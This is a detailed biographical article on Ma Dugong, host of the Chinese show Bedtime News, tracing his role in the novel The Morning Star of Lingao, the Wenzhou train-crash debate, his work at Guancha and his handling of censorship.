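# The career of Ma Dugong (马督工), host of the Chinese commentary show Bedtime News (睡前消息)

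## From structural engineer to forum writer, up to 2011

Ma Dugong (马督工) is a Chinese commentator who hosts Bedtime News (睡前消息), a video show about current affairs in China. The show has about two million subscribers on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform comparable to YouTube. Typical subjects include shortfalls in rural pensions and the mental health of primary-school pupils. Before the show, he was an editor at Guancha (观察者网), a nationalist news and opinion site, and in 2012 he co-wrote a political book, *The Big Goal*. Before that, he was a structural engineer who spent a lot of time on internet forums, where he helped start *The Morning Star of Lingao* (临高启明), a collectively written novel about modern Chinese who travel back to the Ming dynasty and build an industrial society. Commentators also count him among the founding voices of the Industrial Party (工业党), a loose current of online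 opinion rather than a political party.

Much of the record of his early working life is his own account in *First, Dig the Latrines*, a March 2026 interview by the writer Afra Wang, in which he recalled events from fifteen to twenty-three years earlier. He had not answered when Wang tried to interview him for a profile of the novel, but he wrote to her after WIRED published it that January. There is little evidence for the engineering job besides his word. The history of the novel is better documented because Chinese scholars of internet literature took an interest in it from the 2010s on.

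### His names

Ma Qianzu (马前卒) is the older of his two pen names. He used it on the forums and on the 2012 book, and most English-language writing about him still uses it. The name is a stock Chinese phrase for a foot soldier who goes ahead of the horse and, by extension, anyone who does the legwork for somebody else. The first character means "horse" but is also a common surname, so the phrase can pass for a personal name.

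"Dugong" (督工) means to supervise works, or the person who supervises them, so "Ma Dugong" is roughly "Overseer Ma". The name fits his earlier work managing engineering projects. Its resemblance to the English name of a sea mammal is a coincidence.

A third name, Ma Qianzhu (马千瞩), causes confusion because it sounds almost the same as Ma Qianzu, though only the first Chinese character is the same. It belongs to a character in the novel *The Morning Star of Lingao*. Nearly all the active forum participants have counterparts in the novel, so readers easily mix up the two, and Wang found that Ma himself kept mixing the real China with the fictional one as he talked. But because many people wrote and rewrote the novel, Ma Qianzhu's actions in it are not evidence of what Ma Dugong did or believed.

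### The engineering job in Suzhou

Ma worked as a structural engineer in Suzhou, a city in eastern China. Wang gives his employer as the Suzhou Planning & Design Research Institute, while Ma mentions "the Suzhou traffic design institute". These may be two workplaces or two translations of one name. The only episode he dates is from 2003, near the start of his working life, given that he finished primary school in 1992.

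That year, he says, he and his colleagues were building small Excel programs to replace standardised calculation documents, in which engineers worked from site measurements through a fixed series of steps. The programs turned those steps into what Ma calls logic trees, so that somebody could enter the field data and get the answer quickly. His manager said openly that anyone who could build a semi-automatic calculation system this way would get 100,000 yuan a year, which Ma stresses was a lot of money in 2003. Ma did not tell Wang whether he ever earned it.

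From this case, Ma estimated that at least sixty per cent of the staff in most companies used experience to turn some input into some output, work that the technology of 2005 could already have done. He said they kept their jobs because a supervisor could give them spoken instructions or send them on an errand. Ma told the story in 2026 while making an argument about artificial intelligence and employment, which it supported well. The sixty per cent figure is an impression from his own career, with no survey to support it. His claim about the spreadsheets is modest, and there is no particular reason to doubt it.

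### The forum and the novel

Ma was still an engineer when he became a regular on Sonicbbs (SC), a bulletin board system (BBS). Much of the early Chinese internet ran on text forums like this. He says he was well connected and vocal on SC.

According to Dylan Levi King's *China's Exit to Year Zero* (Palladium, 2021), such boards first flourished on the computer networks of elite universities and spread to commercial networks by the early 2000s, when newspapers and television had less room for dissent than in the 1980s. Men with training in science and engineering, like Ma, gathered on boards about military affairs and current events. Ma's own explanation is that an interest shared by one person in a hundred will die out in a single town because the few who have it never meet, but online even one in ten thousand is enough in a country of 1.4 billion. That would make 140,000 people. The figure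 is too high, since only a minority of Chinese had internet access at the time, but a tenth of that number would still fill a forum, and those who had access were disproportionately engineers and science graduates.

The thread that led to the novel began in 2006. Time-travel fiction was already popular on the Chinese internet, and by Ma's account nearly all of it had the same plot, in which one person travels to the past and changes events in small ways. Somebody on SC asked what it would take to build a new society in the past from nothing, and how many people that would need. The participants settled on a rough figure of a few hundred, which was about how many people were active in the discussion. Each of them could therefore imagine going along, and they began to write the story of the expedition in sections, post by post.

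Two years later, in 2008, forum members revived the topic, and their discussion led to three separate collaborative writing projects. The most successful was *The Morning Star of Lingao*, compiled by a member named Xiao Feng. With the other members' permission, he collected ideas from the threads, including Ma's, and tried to turn them into a novel. After several failed attempts by him and other members, he began publishing the story in instalments in 2009 on Qidian, a Chinese web-fiction site, under the pen name "Boaster" (吹牛者).

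In the story, more than 500 people from the early twenty-first century deliberately travel through a wormhole to 1628. They settle in Lingao County on the southern island of Hainan and begin to industrialise it. The writing continued much as it had begun, rather like a role-playing game. Hundreds of contributors played named characters and drafted episodes for them, and thousands more supplied research or reference material. Xiao Feng selected drafts, revised them and fitted them into the main text.

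According to Ma, the book found readers beyond the forum after a deputy editor at Qidian, who was a fan, used his discretion to feature it prominently on the site. The editor told Ma that written Chinese had produced only one successful ensemble novel, the classic *Water Margin*, and that he was giving *Lingao* the chance to be the second. Ma is the only source for this story, but it would help explain how a text so full of technical detail got noticed.

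### What Ma contributed

Ma says that he chose Lingao County as the landing place and that the first text he wrote for the project advised the travellers to dig latrines.

Ma's case for latrines shows how he argued. He started from the premise the forum had agreed on, that several hundred people arrive by ship on a remote island and most are immediately swept up in excitement and ideology. He asked what would go wrong first, where other participants might have debated the new state's constitution. With hundreds of people living in one spot in the seventeenth century, he reasoned, the first crisis would be infectious disease, long before anyone disputed who had the right to rule. The travellers therefore had to deal with their waste before they could do anything else.

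Ma then discussed how power forms in the group, which has no established authority. He reasoned that whoever volunteers to dig latrines, a job nobody wants, gains a standing that no title could give him, and that leadership gradually forms around the person willing to do such work. He says the same was true of the student groups he had organised and the engineering projects he had managed. When Wang asked how his profession had entered the novel, Ma answered that it had done so as "accumulated practical judgment", and hardly at all as technical specifications.

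Ma argues from the number of people and their location to a physical constraint, and from that constraint to a political conclusion, without appealing to values. The first half of the argument is hard to fault. The second half is weaker because it applies a rule of thumb from student societies and building projects, where a larger institution keeps order, to an island that has no such institution. The people who control the weapons or the food there may matter more than the people who dig. The novel does not support him very neatly either, since by his own description the travellers' Senate soon fills with departmental conflicts and factional manoeuvring.

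Wang calls Ma the book's "main author" in the line under her title and "one of *Lingao*'s lead writers" in the text, but Ma claims a smaller role. He told her that he was a core participant in the early phase, that the material cohered into a novel because Xiao Feng turned it into a commercial serial, and that Xiao Feng "held final thematic authority". He compared the project to a dumbbell, with the spontaneous early writing, in which he played a large part, at one end and the long work on an established storyline, which Xiao Feng anchored, at the other.

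Ma's version is the better one, and "early contributor" describes him more accurately than "main author". The published history of the novel names Xiao Feng as the author and Ma as one of many people whose ideas Xiao Feng adapted. Ma's version also goes against his own interest, since he could have let the grander label stand. His participation is well documented, but the claim that he picked the county and wrote about latrines first comes from his own recollection.

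Ma and Wang also disagree about the contributors' motives. She had read the novel as nationalist wish fulfilment. Ma says that every thread on the forums of those years was really about politics, whatever its nominal topic, and that the writers shared a grievance that China's superstructure (the Marxist term for the state, law and culture that rest on an economy) was unworthy of its industry. In the novel they could design a government that was worthy of it. He says nationalism came naturally to a group with a common background, but the plot soon moved beyond it. He concedes that nobody theorised this at the time and calls it a "collective unconscious", so this is a 2026 interpretation of what people were writing in 2006. Even so, it explains how someone could gain a political reputation by discussing sanitation and machine tools.

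That reputation was strong in a small circle. In *Afra Wang on "The Morning Star of Lingao"*, a conversation with the podcast host Kaiser Kuo (2026), Wang said that the novel was never as widely known as a hit film. Its readers were programmers and other technical people, mostly men, who saw themselves as pillars of China's industrialisation. She first heard of it from Chinese cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who admired it as an experiment in decentralised organisation. She also thinks it is very badly written.

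### The Industrial Party, and why he rejects the name

Kuo calls the novel the "ur-text" of the Industrial Party, and some people use the term only for the novel's fans. But the current is older than the novel. According to Palladium, one of its defining moments was an online debate between the forum writers Zhong Qing and Chen Jing in late 2004 and early 2005. Both wanted faster industrial and technological development. Chen accepted the official policy of foreign investment and cheap manufacturing for export. Zhong wanted the state to control key sectors and shield them from competition, and predicted that the economy would collapse if nothing changed.

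*Industrial Party*, a glossary entry by the Center for Strategic Translation, an American project that translates Chinese political texts, defines the group as an internet subculture, typically of young men trained in science or engineering. Its leading writers hold that technological progress is the sole measure of social progress and of a state's legitimacy. They treat the choice between markets and planning, or between political systems, as a technical rather than a moral question. They also see progress as a race between nations, in which those that fall behind suffer, as China did in the century after the Opium War. Beyond this they agree on little, and they have included both communists and democrats. The critic Zhang Yiwu, in the newspaper commentary *“工业党”对世界有其独到阐释*, likewise warns that the name is a rough internet term and does not denote a school of thought, though he too finds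 a common stress on industry and competition between states.

The name "Industrial Party" spread through an essay that Wang Xiaodong, a nationalist writer born in 1955, published in January 2011. An English translation appears in the Center for Strategic Translation's *A Study of the “Industrial Party” and the “Sentimental Party”* (2023). Wang divided Chinese opinion into an Industrial Party, who think like engineers, and a Sentimental Party, who attend to rhetoric, art and moral feeling. He placed himself in the former and credited both terms to a newspaper reporter. The *Lingao* thread had opened on SC in 2006, before anyone there could have used the name.

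Ma told Wang that he has "consistently rejected that label", because he never advocated industry for its own sake. The Center for Strategic Translation calls it a "self-chosen moniker", which is true of Wang Xiaodong and others who adopted it but, by Ma's account, not of him. In 2011, he says, most Chinese had not yet grasped that they lived in the world's largest industrial economy, so the truth about industry was being neglected. He says he would argue the other side if the majority ever came to worship investment regardless of returns or human welfare.

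Ma objects to the Industrial Party label, but others apply it because of what he wrote, and it fits that writing closely. He believes that whoever represents the most advanced productive forces should hold state power, which is closer to the Industrial Party's core belief than the views of many willing members. His Marxism does not set him apart either, because the movement has included communists from the start. The better reason for his objection is the complaint he says *Lingao* encoded, that China's political order lagged behind its industry, and building more factories alone would not have fixed that.

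## The Wenzhou train crash, The Big Goal and the years at Guancha, 2011 to 2019

Ma divides his media career into two halves of a little over seven years each, the first as an editor at Guancha and the second with his own channel. An argument about the Wenzhou train crash, and then the book *The Big Goal*, led him from the engineering office to the editor's job. When Wang told him that many people date his breakthrough to the crash, he called it "a moment of seizing media oxygen".

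### The collision and the press

On the evening of 23 July 2011, train D3115 from Hangzhou was travelling at 16 kilometres an hour along a viaduct near Wenzhou, in the eastern province of Zhejiang, with 558 people aboard. Lightning nearby had disrupted the line. At 20:30, train D301 from Beijing, carrying 1,072 people, ran into the back of D3115 at 99 kilometres an hour, according to Xia Gang in *「新興国・老大党」の蹉跌と試練*. The crash killed 40 people and injured 192. It was the first fatal accident for this family of high-speed trains, which had entered service in April 2007.

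Signalling experts could hardly believe the news of the Wenzhou crash. In *End of the high-speed myth?*, Lu Zongshu, Shen Nianzu and Zhu Yang reported that the line and trains used mature European technology, and that the experts had thought a collision impossible even if the drivers fell asleep.

The Ministry of Railways was already unpopular. Its showpiece line between Beijing and Shanghai had opened on 30 June and had broken down daily since 10 July, leaving passengers in hot carriages without air conditioning. The China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese journalism, pointed out that the ministry's apology was only one line long.

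After the crash, workers buried the front of a train and some wrecked parts in a pit beside the viaduct. An unnamed railway employee told the *Zhengzhou Evening News* (30 July 2011) that nobody was destroying evidence. He said the site was too narrow for the heavy rescue equipment, and that crews had also buried wreckage after an earlier accident, once investigators had finished with it. Someone caught up in the Wenzhou accident replied that even after a scrape between two cars, the police establish who was at fault before anyone clears the road. He also complained that the authorities had ended the search and reopened the line within 72 hours of the crash, the best period for finding survivors.

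Chinese internet users posted about 26 million messages about the crash within ten days. Officials tried to limit the coverage, and Index on Censorship's *Deadly high speed train crash marks watershed moment for Chinese media* (2011) described a backlash from reporters who defied them. When Premier Wen Jiabao held a press conference at the site, mainland reporters' questions were as pointed as foreign reporters' questions. Ed Zhang's *Press points finger at greedy and callous railways officials* (2011) called the week a moment of glory for the Chinese press and praised its editorials for their commitment to humanist values, but Ma thought the press had those values wrong.

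### The argument from road deaths

Ma still defended his argument when he described it to Wang in 2026, though he may have worded it differently in 2011. He says much of the coverage implied that China should stop building high-speed railways and turn to private cars. He argues that people who do not take trains still travel, and that far more people die on roads than on railways, so a shift from rail to road would cause more deaths over time than accidents like Wenzhou. Because all large infrastructure carries some risk, he says, one disaster that kills many people at once does not justify condemning the whole project.

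He then argues that anyone who takes humanist values seriously has to speak for all the dead, including the "hundreds of thousands" he says die on China's roads each year. These people die a few at a time, with no dramatic pictures and nobody to plead for them. He calls it "theatrics" when the press mourns only the visible victims.

The Chinese police recorded about 62,000 road deaths in 2011, well below Ma's "hundreds of thousands". The World Health Organization, which corrects for deaths that the police miss, estimated about 276,000 for 2010, which supports his figure. However, both totals include the victims of lorries, buses and motorcycles, while Ma was referring to people killed by private cars.

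The comparison holds even with the lower figure. By the police count, 40 people died on the roads about every six hours, and by the WHO's estimate, in little more than an hour. Far more people travelled by road, but not enough to explain the gap. The new trains had run for four years with 40 deaths, while the police had counted at least 240,000 on the roads. For the two to be equally dangerous per kilometre, people would have had to travel about 6,000 times as far by road as by high-speed train, and the real ratio was far lower.

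Scientific American's *Bullet Train Crash and Bus Fire in China Raise Questions about Transit Safety* reported that the crash and a fire on a long-distance bus had together killed 80 people within two days. The train toll then stood at 39, which leaves 41 deaths from the bus fire. Though about as deadly as the crash, the fire did not lead to a national argument about whether China should have buses.

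### What the critics were asking

Ma's account of what the critics wanted is the weaker part of his case. *Conceiving Chinese Speed*, Xiao's history of the politics of Chinese high-speed rail, discusses several of the best-known critics, none of whom asked for more cars. In a widely read post three days after the crash, the blogger Tong Dahuan begged China to slow down and "wait for your people, wait for your soul". He was criticising the pace of development in general, and his examples included collapsing bridges and dangerous roads. The commentator Shi Longhong asked who had authorised such a hasty and immature project without public debate.

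The economist Lang Xianping did oppose the high-speed programme itself. He argued that it moved resources from ordinary people to the government and foreign investors, and he wanted China to rely more on the cheap, slower "green-skin" trains. Road deaths are not a direct rebuttal to Lang, since passengers on slow trains are not on the road either. Ma could reply that the old railways were already short of capacity, so building fewer new lines would have pushed some travellers onto the roads. That argument would need figures on how many passengers would have switched. He could add that slower trains crash too, as in 2008, when a collision on the older Jinan–Qingdao line killed 72 people, almost twice as many as Wenzhou.

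Most of the critics Xiao describes were asking how the ministry had let the crash happen and who would be held responsible. Someone could accept every number in Ma's comparison and still want to know why the signalling failed. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its investigation that December and blamed "critical defects in railway signal design", careless safety checks and a badly organised response to the lightning fault. These were mistakes, not inherent risks of high-speed rail, and a country that plans to keep building railways has all the more reason to find out who made them.

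Ma did not answer this objection when he discussed the crash again with Wang. He blamed the coverage on China's media market, where "script writers" who produce drama crowd out analysis because there is no press law or enforced standard of accuracy. He also distinguished democracy, which requires the majority to face reality, from populism, which flatters its feelings. His complaint may be fair about some of the coverage, but it poorly describes reporters who asked the premier about a signalling system.

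Elsewhere in the interview he comes close to the critics' position. He complained that no official had been held to account for the overinvestment behind China's debts and property crisis, and said that a bureaucracy responds only to reward and punishment. If so, the people demanding punishments at the railway ministry in 2011 were helping rail safety.

Arguments like his, that the railways are safe on average, can also help officials avoid questions about a particular accident. Xiao finds that after Wenzhou the railway authorities lowered some train speeds but attributed the change to maintenance costs and ticket prices, and that experts then used such calculations to treat public doubts as needless. Ma was a private commentator in 2011 and had no such power.

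Ma says the network would have been built without him, but that if he sped it up by even a fraction of a per cent, that matters in a project with hundreds of millions of users. Even this modest claim is hard to test, because four days after the crash the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, was already writing that the policy of developing high-speed rail would not change.

The argument over the crash helped Ma's reputation more than it helped the railways. The name "Industrial Party" was six months old when the trains collided, and the crash gave its supporters a concrete dispute in which to use it. The notes to Kuo's podcast call Wenzhou "the debate that defined the Industrial Party", and Wang describes Ma as one of the party's most recognisable voices in it. Ma thinks it was misleading to set an industrial party against a sentimental one, because he sees no coherent sentimental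 party, only the habits of a bad media market.

### The Big Goal

In 2012 Ma, writing as Ma Qianzu, published *The Big Goal: Our Political Negotiation with This World* (大目标:我们与这个世界的政治协商) with four co-authors. All five were born in the 1980s, about thirty years after Wang Xiaodong, the nationalist whose 2011 essay had spread the Industrial Party's name.

The title phrase of *The Big Goal*, *da mubiao*, had already appeared in the subtitle of *Unhappy China*, a 2009 nationalist bestseller that Wang Xiaodong co-wrote. The Center for Strategic Translation renders it there as "the Grand Vision". The phrase is ordinary enough that this could be a coincidence, but the writers who took an interest in one book would certainly have known the other. The subtitle of *The Big Goal* is more pointed, because its term for "political negotiation" also appears in the official name of the Chinese People's Political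 Consultative Conference, the state's advisory body, whose members discuss policy but do not decide it. In 2026 Ma was still complaining that engineers and private businesses get at most a consultative role in Chinese politics.

Lu Nanfeng and Wu Jing's 2018 study *Historical Transformation and Grand Narrative*, translated into English by David Ownby, is the main scholarly account of the book's place in the movement. They see the movement as a reaction to the liberals in the intellectual debates of the 1990s, and say that by 2011 its writers were arguing that only better industry and technology could rise above the differences between parties and ideologies. In this view, the "big goal" is industrialisation, and free markets and universal values have no special standing.

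Others have called *The Big Goal* the manifesto of this current, and the label is understandable. Until then the Industrial Party's ideas were scattered over forum threads, blog posts and the *Lingao* novel. Wang Xiaodong's essay had supplied a name, but it began as a celebration of a new fighter aircraft. *The Big Goal* was a whole book of political argument by people of the forum generation. Because it has five authors, it is an uncertain guide to what Ma himself believed.

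Publishing the thesis as a book mattered as much to his career as the thesis itself. An editor could not easily hire someone based on forum posts under a pen name or an uncertain share in a collective novel. A published book was a more conventional qualification, and it appeared in the year that a new website was looking for writers.

### Guancha

Eric Li, a Shanghai-born venture capitalist with degrees from Berkeley and Stanford, launched Guancha in Shanghai in 2012. It grew out of Social Observer, a platform that the Shanghai Chunqiu Development Strategy Research Institute had set up in 2010. The institute still part-owns Guancha. The site publishes news and essays by academics, including its co-founder Zhang Weiwei, who had defended the "China model" in a 2011 debate with the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Its politics are generally favourable to the government. Li has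 written for Western newspapers and magazines against liberal democracy and in praise of what he considers China's meritocracy.

Lu and Wu report that Ma and several other Industrial Party writers joined the site and tried to use it to spread their ideas. Summaries of their study date this to either 2012 or 2013. Ma's own figures suggest 2012 at the latest, since two periods of more than seven years, counted back from March 2026, would have begun by March 2012.

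Guancha argued that the Chinese system worked, and Ma could defend that system's most conspicuous project with statistics, as an engineer would. In return, he got a salary and a national audience. But Ma thought China's political order lagged behind its industry, while Zhang and Li held up that order as a model. The Center for Strategic Translation says of the Industrial Party in general that its members support the Communist Party only as long as it is useful for industrialisation.

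Ma told Wang that he had "leveraged the platform of Guancha" in the debate over the Wenzhou crash, but the site did not exist when the crash happened in July 2011. He may have written for Social Observer, which did. A simpler explanation is that he began the argument elsewhere and continued it at Guancha, since the dispute over high-speed rail lasted for years, and that in 2026 he conflated the two stages. Either way, the crash came before his job at Guancha proper, and the argument more likely helped him get the job than resulted from it.

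His title at Guancha is also uncertain. Wang calls him a former "chief editor", while Ma says only that he was "an editor". Chinese media titles translate loosely, and the head of one section could be called a "chief editor" in English. Ma's own wording is safer. He told Wang that China has one and a half real journalists and that he is the one, so he would have had little reason to leave out a higher title if he had held it.

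He told Wang little about the daily work but explained how he thinks an editor should work. In his view, good media carries "rational content, but delivered with as much emotional force as possible". An editor should choose the most striking pictures and the most affecting human stories, because audiences respond to them, but decide what to publish on rational grounds. This is close to what he accused the press of doing after Wenzhou. He thinks the difference is whether the underlying analysis is sound, but this standard relies heavily on the editor's judgment of his own analysis.

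Wang calls Guancha the hub of Industrial Party thinking during the movement's best years, most of which Ma spent there. The audience grew as relations with the United States worsened. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, when Washington began to restrict the Chinese telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei, Chinese readers turned to the Industrial Party's statistics-filled essays to understand what was happening. In August 2019 Guancha ran an essay by Yu Liang whose title called the Industrial Party's outlook "a neglected humanistic spirit". Ma makes much the same claim about counting the dead on the roads.

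The job also changed his position with the authorities. A forum writer who offended the censors could disappear from view. Ma says that his "previous media credentials", presumably from Guancha, let him make mistakes without being thrown out at once, and that he had learned what to avoid by the time he lost them. By about the start of 2019 he was using that experience on his own channel.

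## Bedtime News since 2019: founding, production and survival

Ma told Wang that he had spent "seven-plus years" on his own channel, which would mean he started no later than March 2019. The Movie Database, a volunteer-edited catalogue of films and television, dates the first episode of Bedtime News to 12 July 2019, about six years and eight months before the interview.

The gap is small. Ma said his career divided "roughly" in half, so he may have rounded up, or the channel may be a few months older than the show. Summer 2019 is the best available date for the show itself. The possible rounding also makes the estimate of when he joined Guancha less certain, because he may have rounded both halves of his career up to seven years.

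The catalogue lists 31 episodes between that first date and 18 October 2019, slightly more than two a week. The last ran 16 minutes. Volunteers later added headings for five more seasons but never filled in the episodes, so the early pace may not have lasted.

Wang translates the title as "Bedtime Stories", which sounds gentler than the original because *xiaoxi* (消息) means news. She describes the show as a mixture of Jon Stewart, the American satirical host, and the explainers of the news site Vox. The volunteers' tags for the show include social security, population, tax, education, medicine and socialism. These tags fit the two subjects Wang highlights, rural pensions and the mental health of primary-school pupils, and differ greatly from the topics that made Ma well known, railways and factories.

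Ma would say that he talks about whatever most people are neglecting, which was industry in 2011 and is something else now. Wang thinks he has changed, and hears "something closer to disenchantment" in him, which she says much of his generation shares after years of overcapacity and a property collapse. The show's subjects fit either account. A Marxist could take up pensions without changing his mind, since they concern who gets the wealth that industry produces.

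Ma thinks a programme like Bedtime News should give its viewers what he calls "navigable instructions". He says it is useless to tell somebody lost in a forest to try hard to find the path, and more useful to tell them to find water and follow it downstream, because rivers lead to settlements. Giving such advice means saying openly what is wrong, and he thinks a journalist who is unwilling to make enemies is not doing the job.

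The theory suits a programme about pensions, where viewers can use an accurate account of what they will receive, but it suits his advice about artificial intelligence less well. He told Wang that existing AI could already displace 99 per cent of people, and that his way of standing with the majority was to tell them to move faster. If he is right about the 99 per cent, moving faster can help a few people get ahead of the others but can't help the majority.

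### Who makes the show

Besides Ma, The Movie Database's credits for Bedtime News list a news reader called Jingjing (静静), an illustrator, three scriptwriters and a mascot named Danjuan (蛋卷), or "Egg Roll". The separate credit for a news reader suggests that Jingjing reads out the items and Ma comments on them. Since the show has three scriptwriters, some of what he says on air is presumably other people's work, as in *Lingao* and *The Big Goal*.

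One copy of the database entry lists the production company as Ma Qianzu Studio (马前卒工作室), named after his older pen name. The entry gives no start date for the company's role, and the company may not have made the show from the beginning.

Ma told Wang that he no longer hires research assistants, because AI is "adequate" for finding sources, summarising documents and doing a first review. He had made the same argument about engineers and spreadsheets. The claim is believable, since language models could do these tasks well by 2026. But they are only the early stages of the work, and Ma did not say that AI writes the scripts or decides what is fit to broadcast. He expects a complaint every week, so he has good reason to have a person check the facts. He also did not say how many assistants he used to employ, so the amount of money or labour saved is unknown.

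He was even vaguer about income. His only remark about it was that other experienced people avoid this kind of work because it "does not make big money" and carries safety risks.

### The Dushan film

On 12 July 2020 a 22-minute film called *How Dushan Burnt 40 Billion* appeared on the Chinese social media platform Weibo. Ma is widely credited as its host, but news reports from that week name only the studio, Guan Video (观视频) of Shanghai, which is generally regarded as Guancha's video arm. If the credit is right, Ma was still working with Guancha, his old employer, a year after Bedtime News began. His own studio would then have taken over later, and the two halves of his career would overlap more than he suggested to Wang.

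Dushan is a county of about 360,000 people in Guizhou, one of the poorest parts of China. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's debt-fuelled county admits 'reckless borrowing'*, the county began a building spree in 2016 that included a 99.9-metre wooden tower, which it hoped would earn a Guinness World Record. The tower cost 200 million yuan, and the film showed it abandoned. Sixth Tone's *Unfinished Vanity Projects a Debt Trap for Guizhou County* describes the film as a series of unfinished buildings and empty streets, with a shocked host questioning the logic of spending billions in so small a place.

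Whoever presented it, the film closely follows Ma's recipe for good media. Its argument is based on a number, 40 billion yuan of debt, or about 111,000 yuan per resident, and its pictures add the emotion.

Cao (2020), in *Documentary exposes county's costly vanity projects*, reported more than 27 million views and 90,000 reposts by the Wednesday, three days after the documentary's release. The county had replied on the Tuesday that it had been dealing with the projects since 2019. It said that 18 were complete, 32 were under construction and 17 were due for redesign, but did not say how much it owed.

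On 16 July the prefecture that administers Dushan put the county's remaining debt at 13.5 billion yuan as of June, much lower than the film's figure. Both figures could be accurate, because the prefecture was counting only outstanding debt, while the film may have been counting everything the county had borrowed. The total also depends on whose debts count as the county's. The South China Morning Post's *Does one county's debt woes highlight the potential pitfalls* explained that Chinese local governments often borrow through separate companies, and that Dushan had set up dozens of them. The same commentary put 40 billion yuan at about forty times the county's annual revenue. On that basis, even the prefecture's figure was more than thirteen years' revenue.

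Dushan was also a fairly safe target. The official newspaper of the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency had criticised its finances in 2019. That August, investigators had opened a case against Pan Zhili, the former county party secretary, and by the time the film appeared a court had heard charges of bribery and abuse of power against him. The film brought a mass audience to a scandal that the party had already acknowledged. Even so, it drew public statements about the projects and the debt from two levels of government within four days.

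Pan's prosecution contradicts Ma's statement to Wang that no official had been held accountable for the overinvestment of those years. The provincial authorities specifically accused Pan of borrowing blindly. Ma could answer that punishing one county secretary does not change what other officials stand to gain. The South China Morning Post commentary supports that point. It argued that local governments can borrow without expecting to face the consequences because the province implicitly guarantees the county's debts and Beijing implicitly guarantees the province's. It cited He Keng, a member of the national legislature, who had said that no local government in China intends to repay its debts.

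### Complaints and deletions

Ma says he receives about one legal notice or formal complaint a week from a large company or a local government, and has "a significant deletion or suspension" about every three to four months. At those rates, the show would have drawn roughly 350 notices or complaints and 20 to 27 deletions or suspensions by March 2026.

Ma gets at least a dozen complaints for every deletion or suspension, so most complaints do not lead to a serious penalty. Most episodes survive too. If the show kept up its 2019 pace of about 110 episodes a year, and each penalty removed one episode, viewers would lose about one in thirty. A suspension does more damage because it can silence the whole channel for a time. Ma did not say how many of the penalties were suspensions.

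All of this comes from Ma's own account. Wang asked him about censorship over his positions on the Russia-Ukraine war and suggested that the censors had "cancelled" him before. Ma did not deny it but gave no dates or titles. He said that asking which incident had shaped him was like asking what he had eaten for breakfast.

Ma has good reasons to be vague, since discussing a deleted episode with a foreign audience could cause more trouble. He also has reasons to exaggerate. He added that most Chinese journalists have never had such an experience, so a higher number of complaints makes him look braver. The figures are best read as a rough indication that official pressure is a routine part of the job.

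### The dark room

Ma explains his survival with an image from an earlier interview. He says the Chinese media are like a dark room containing ten pieces of furniture that nobody may bump into. Nobody necessarily put the furniture there on purpose. A journalist has to move around the room after the door closes, and if he kicks something and shouts, he is out of the game.

The furniture stands for forbidden subjects, and the room is dark because no list of them is published. Journalists can find the limits only by running into them, and most who do are thrown out before they learn much. Ma's old media credentials protected him from that, so he could "intern" in the room, as he put it, until he learned where the limits were.

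In Ma's telling, the journalist who gets thrown out has kicked the furniture and then shouted about it. This suggests that the authorities will tolerate some mistakes if whoever makes them accepts the penalty quietly. It would explain why Ma talks so calmly about deletions and will not discuss particular ones.

The comparison to furniture, which stays in place, works less well for new subjects. A war or an epidemic can make a topic dangerous overnight, and years of experience help little with a limit that did not exist the week before. Wang's question about Ukraine concerned such a subject.

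Skill may not fully explain his survival either. In the same interview, Ma said that he has no formal protection but does have informal protection, which "can't be discussed publicly". He did not say who provides it or what it covers. If somebody influential is shielding him, an equally skilled journalist without such a patron might not last. Ma's image of a room full of furniture is the more flattering explanation because it credits his own experience, and it is the only one he is free to give in detail. His survival probably depends on both skill and protection, and perhaps also on choosing targets like Dushan, where the party has already found fault.

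### The claim to a monopoly

Ma told Wang that his show is "the only national editorial voice currently operating in China". He first said in 2025 that the Chinese media has one and a half real journalists. The half is Hu Xijin, the former editor of the nationalist tabloid *Global Times*. Ma said the several million other people who work in the Chinese media add up to zero.

Wang cited Chai Jing, a former state television presenter, as a counterexample. In 2015 Chai paid for and released *Under the Dome*, a documentary about air pollution that drew hundreds of millions of views before censors removed it within days. She now lives abroad and has 1.1 million followers on YouTube. Ma replied that she no longer has a public voice in China, where she is at most a ghost in the internet's memory. He is right that a channel on YouTube, which China blocks, is no substitute for an audience at home.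 But his reply rules out only one rival, and censors had already shut her out.

Taken literally, the claim is false. The *People's Daily* and other state newspapers publish editorials for the whole country, and *Caixin*, a business magazine known for its investigations, also publishes commentary. Ma would presumably say that the state papers only repeat the official line and that *Caixin* has few readers. Enough such exclusions would make the claim true, but it would then depend on his judgement of what counts as a real voice.

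His audience is also modest for a national commentator. His two million subscribers are equal to about one in 700 of China's population, and some of them will have stopped watching. A single programme can reach more people than subscribe, as the 27 million views of the Dushan film suggest, but few programmes spread as widely.

Wang writes that Ma "is no longer the most influential public intellectual in China today", and then that China no longer has any public intellectuals. She and Ma both think that independent public argument in China has almost disappeared, but they disagree about whether his show is an exception.

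Her more moderate description of him as "one of the few still active online", still willing to speak out and with a huge following, is the most convincing. It fits what Ma says about the dark room, where dozens or perhaps hundreds of people have learned to move around. He says he seems to be the only one of them willing to stay, but offers no evidence about what the others are doing.

Ma's claim is more persuasive as a description of how hard it would be to start a rival show. He says that current media regulations effectively rule out a second programme like his. A newcomer would lack the credentials that protected him while he learned, and people who already have the experience can earn more elsewhere with less risk. These barriers would protect any established commentator, regardless of the programme's quality.

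Ma admits that the monopoly is small and that he has little power to shape what is coming, because journalists are by nature observers. He plans to spend the next several years defending the position he has. That plan is hard to reconcile with his belief that a journalist has to make enemies, because making fewer enemies would be the surest way to keep the show online.
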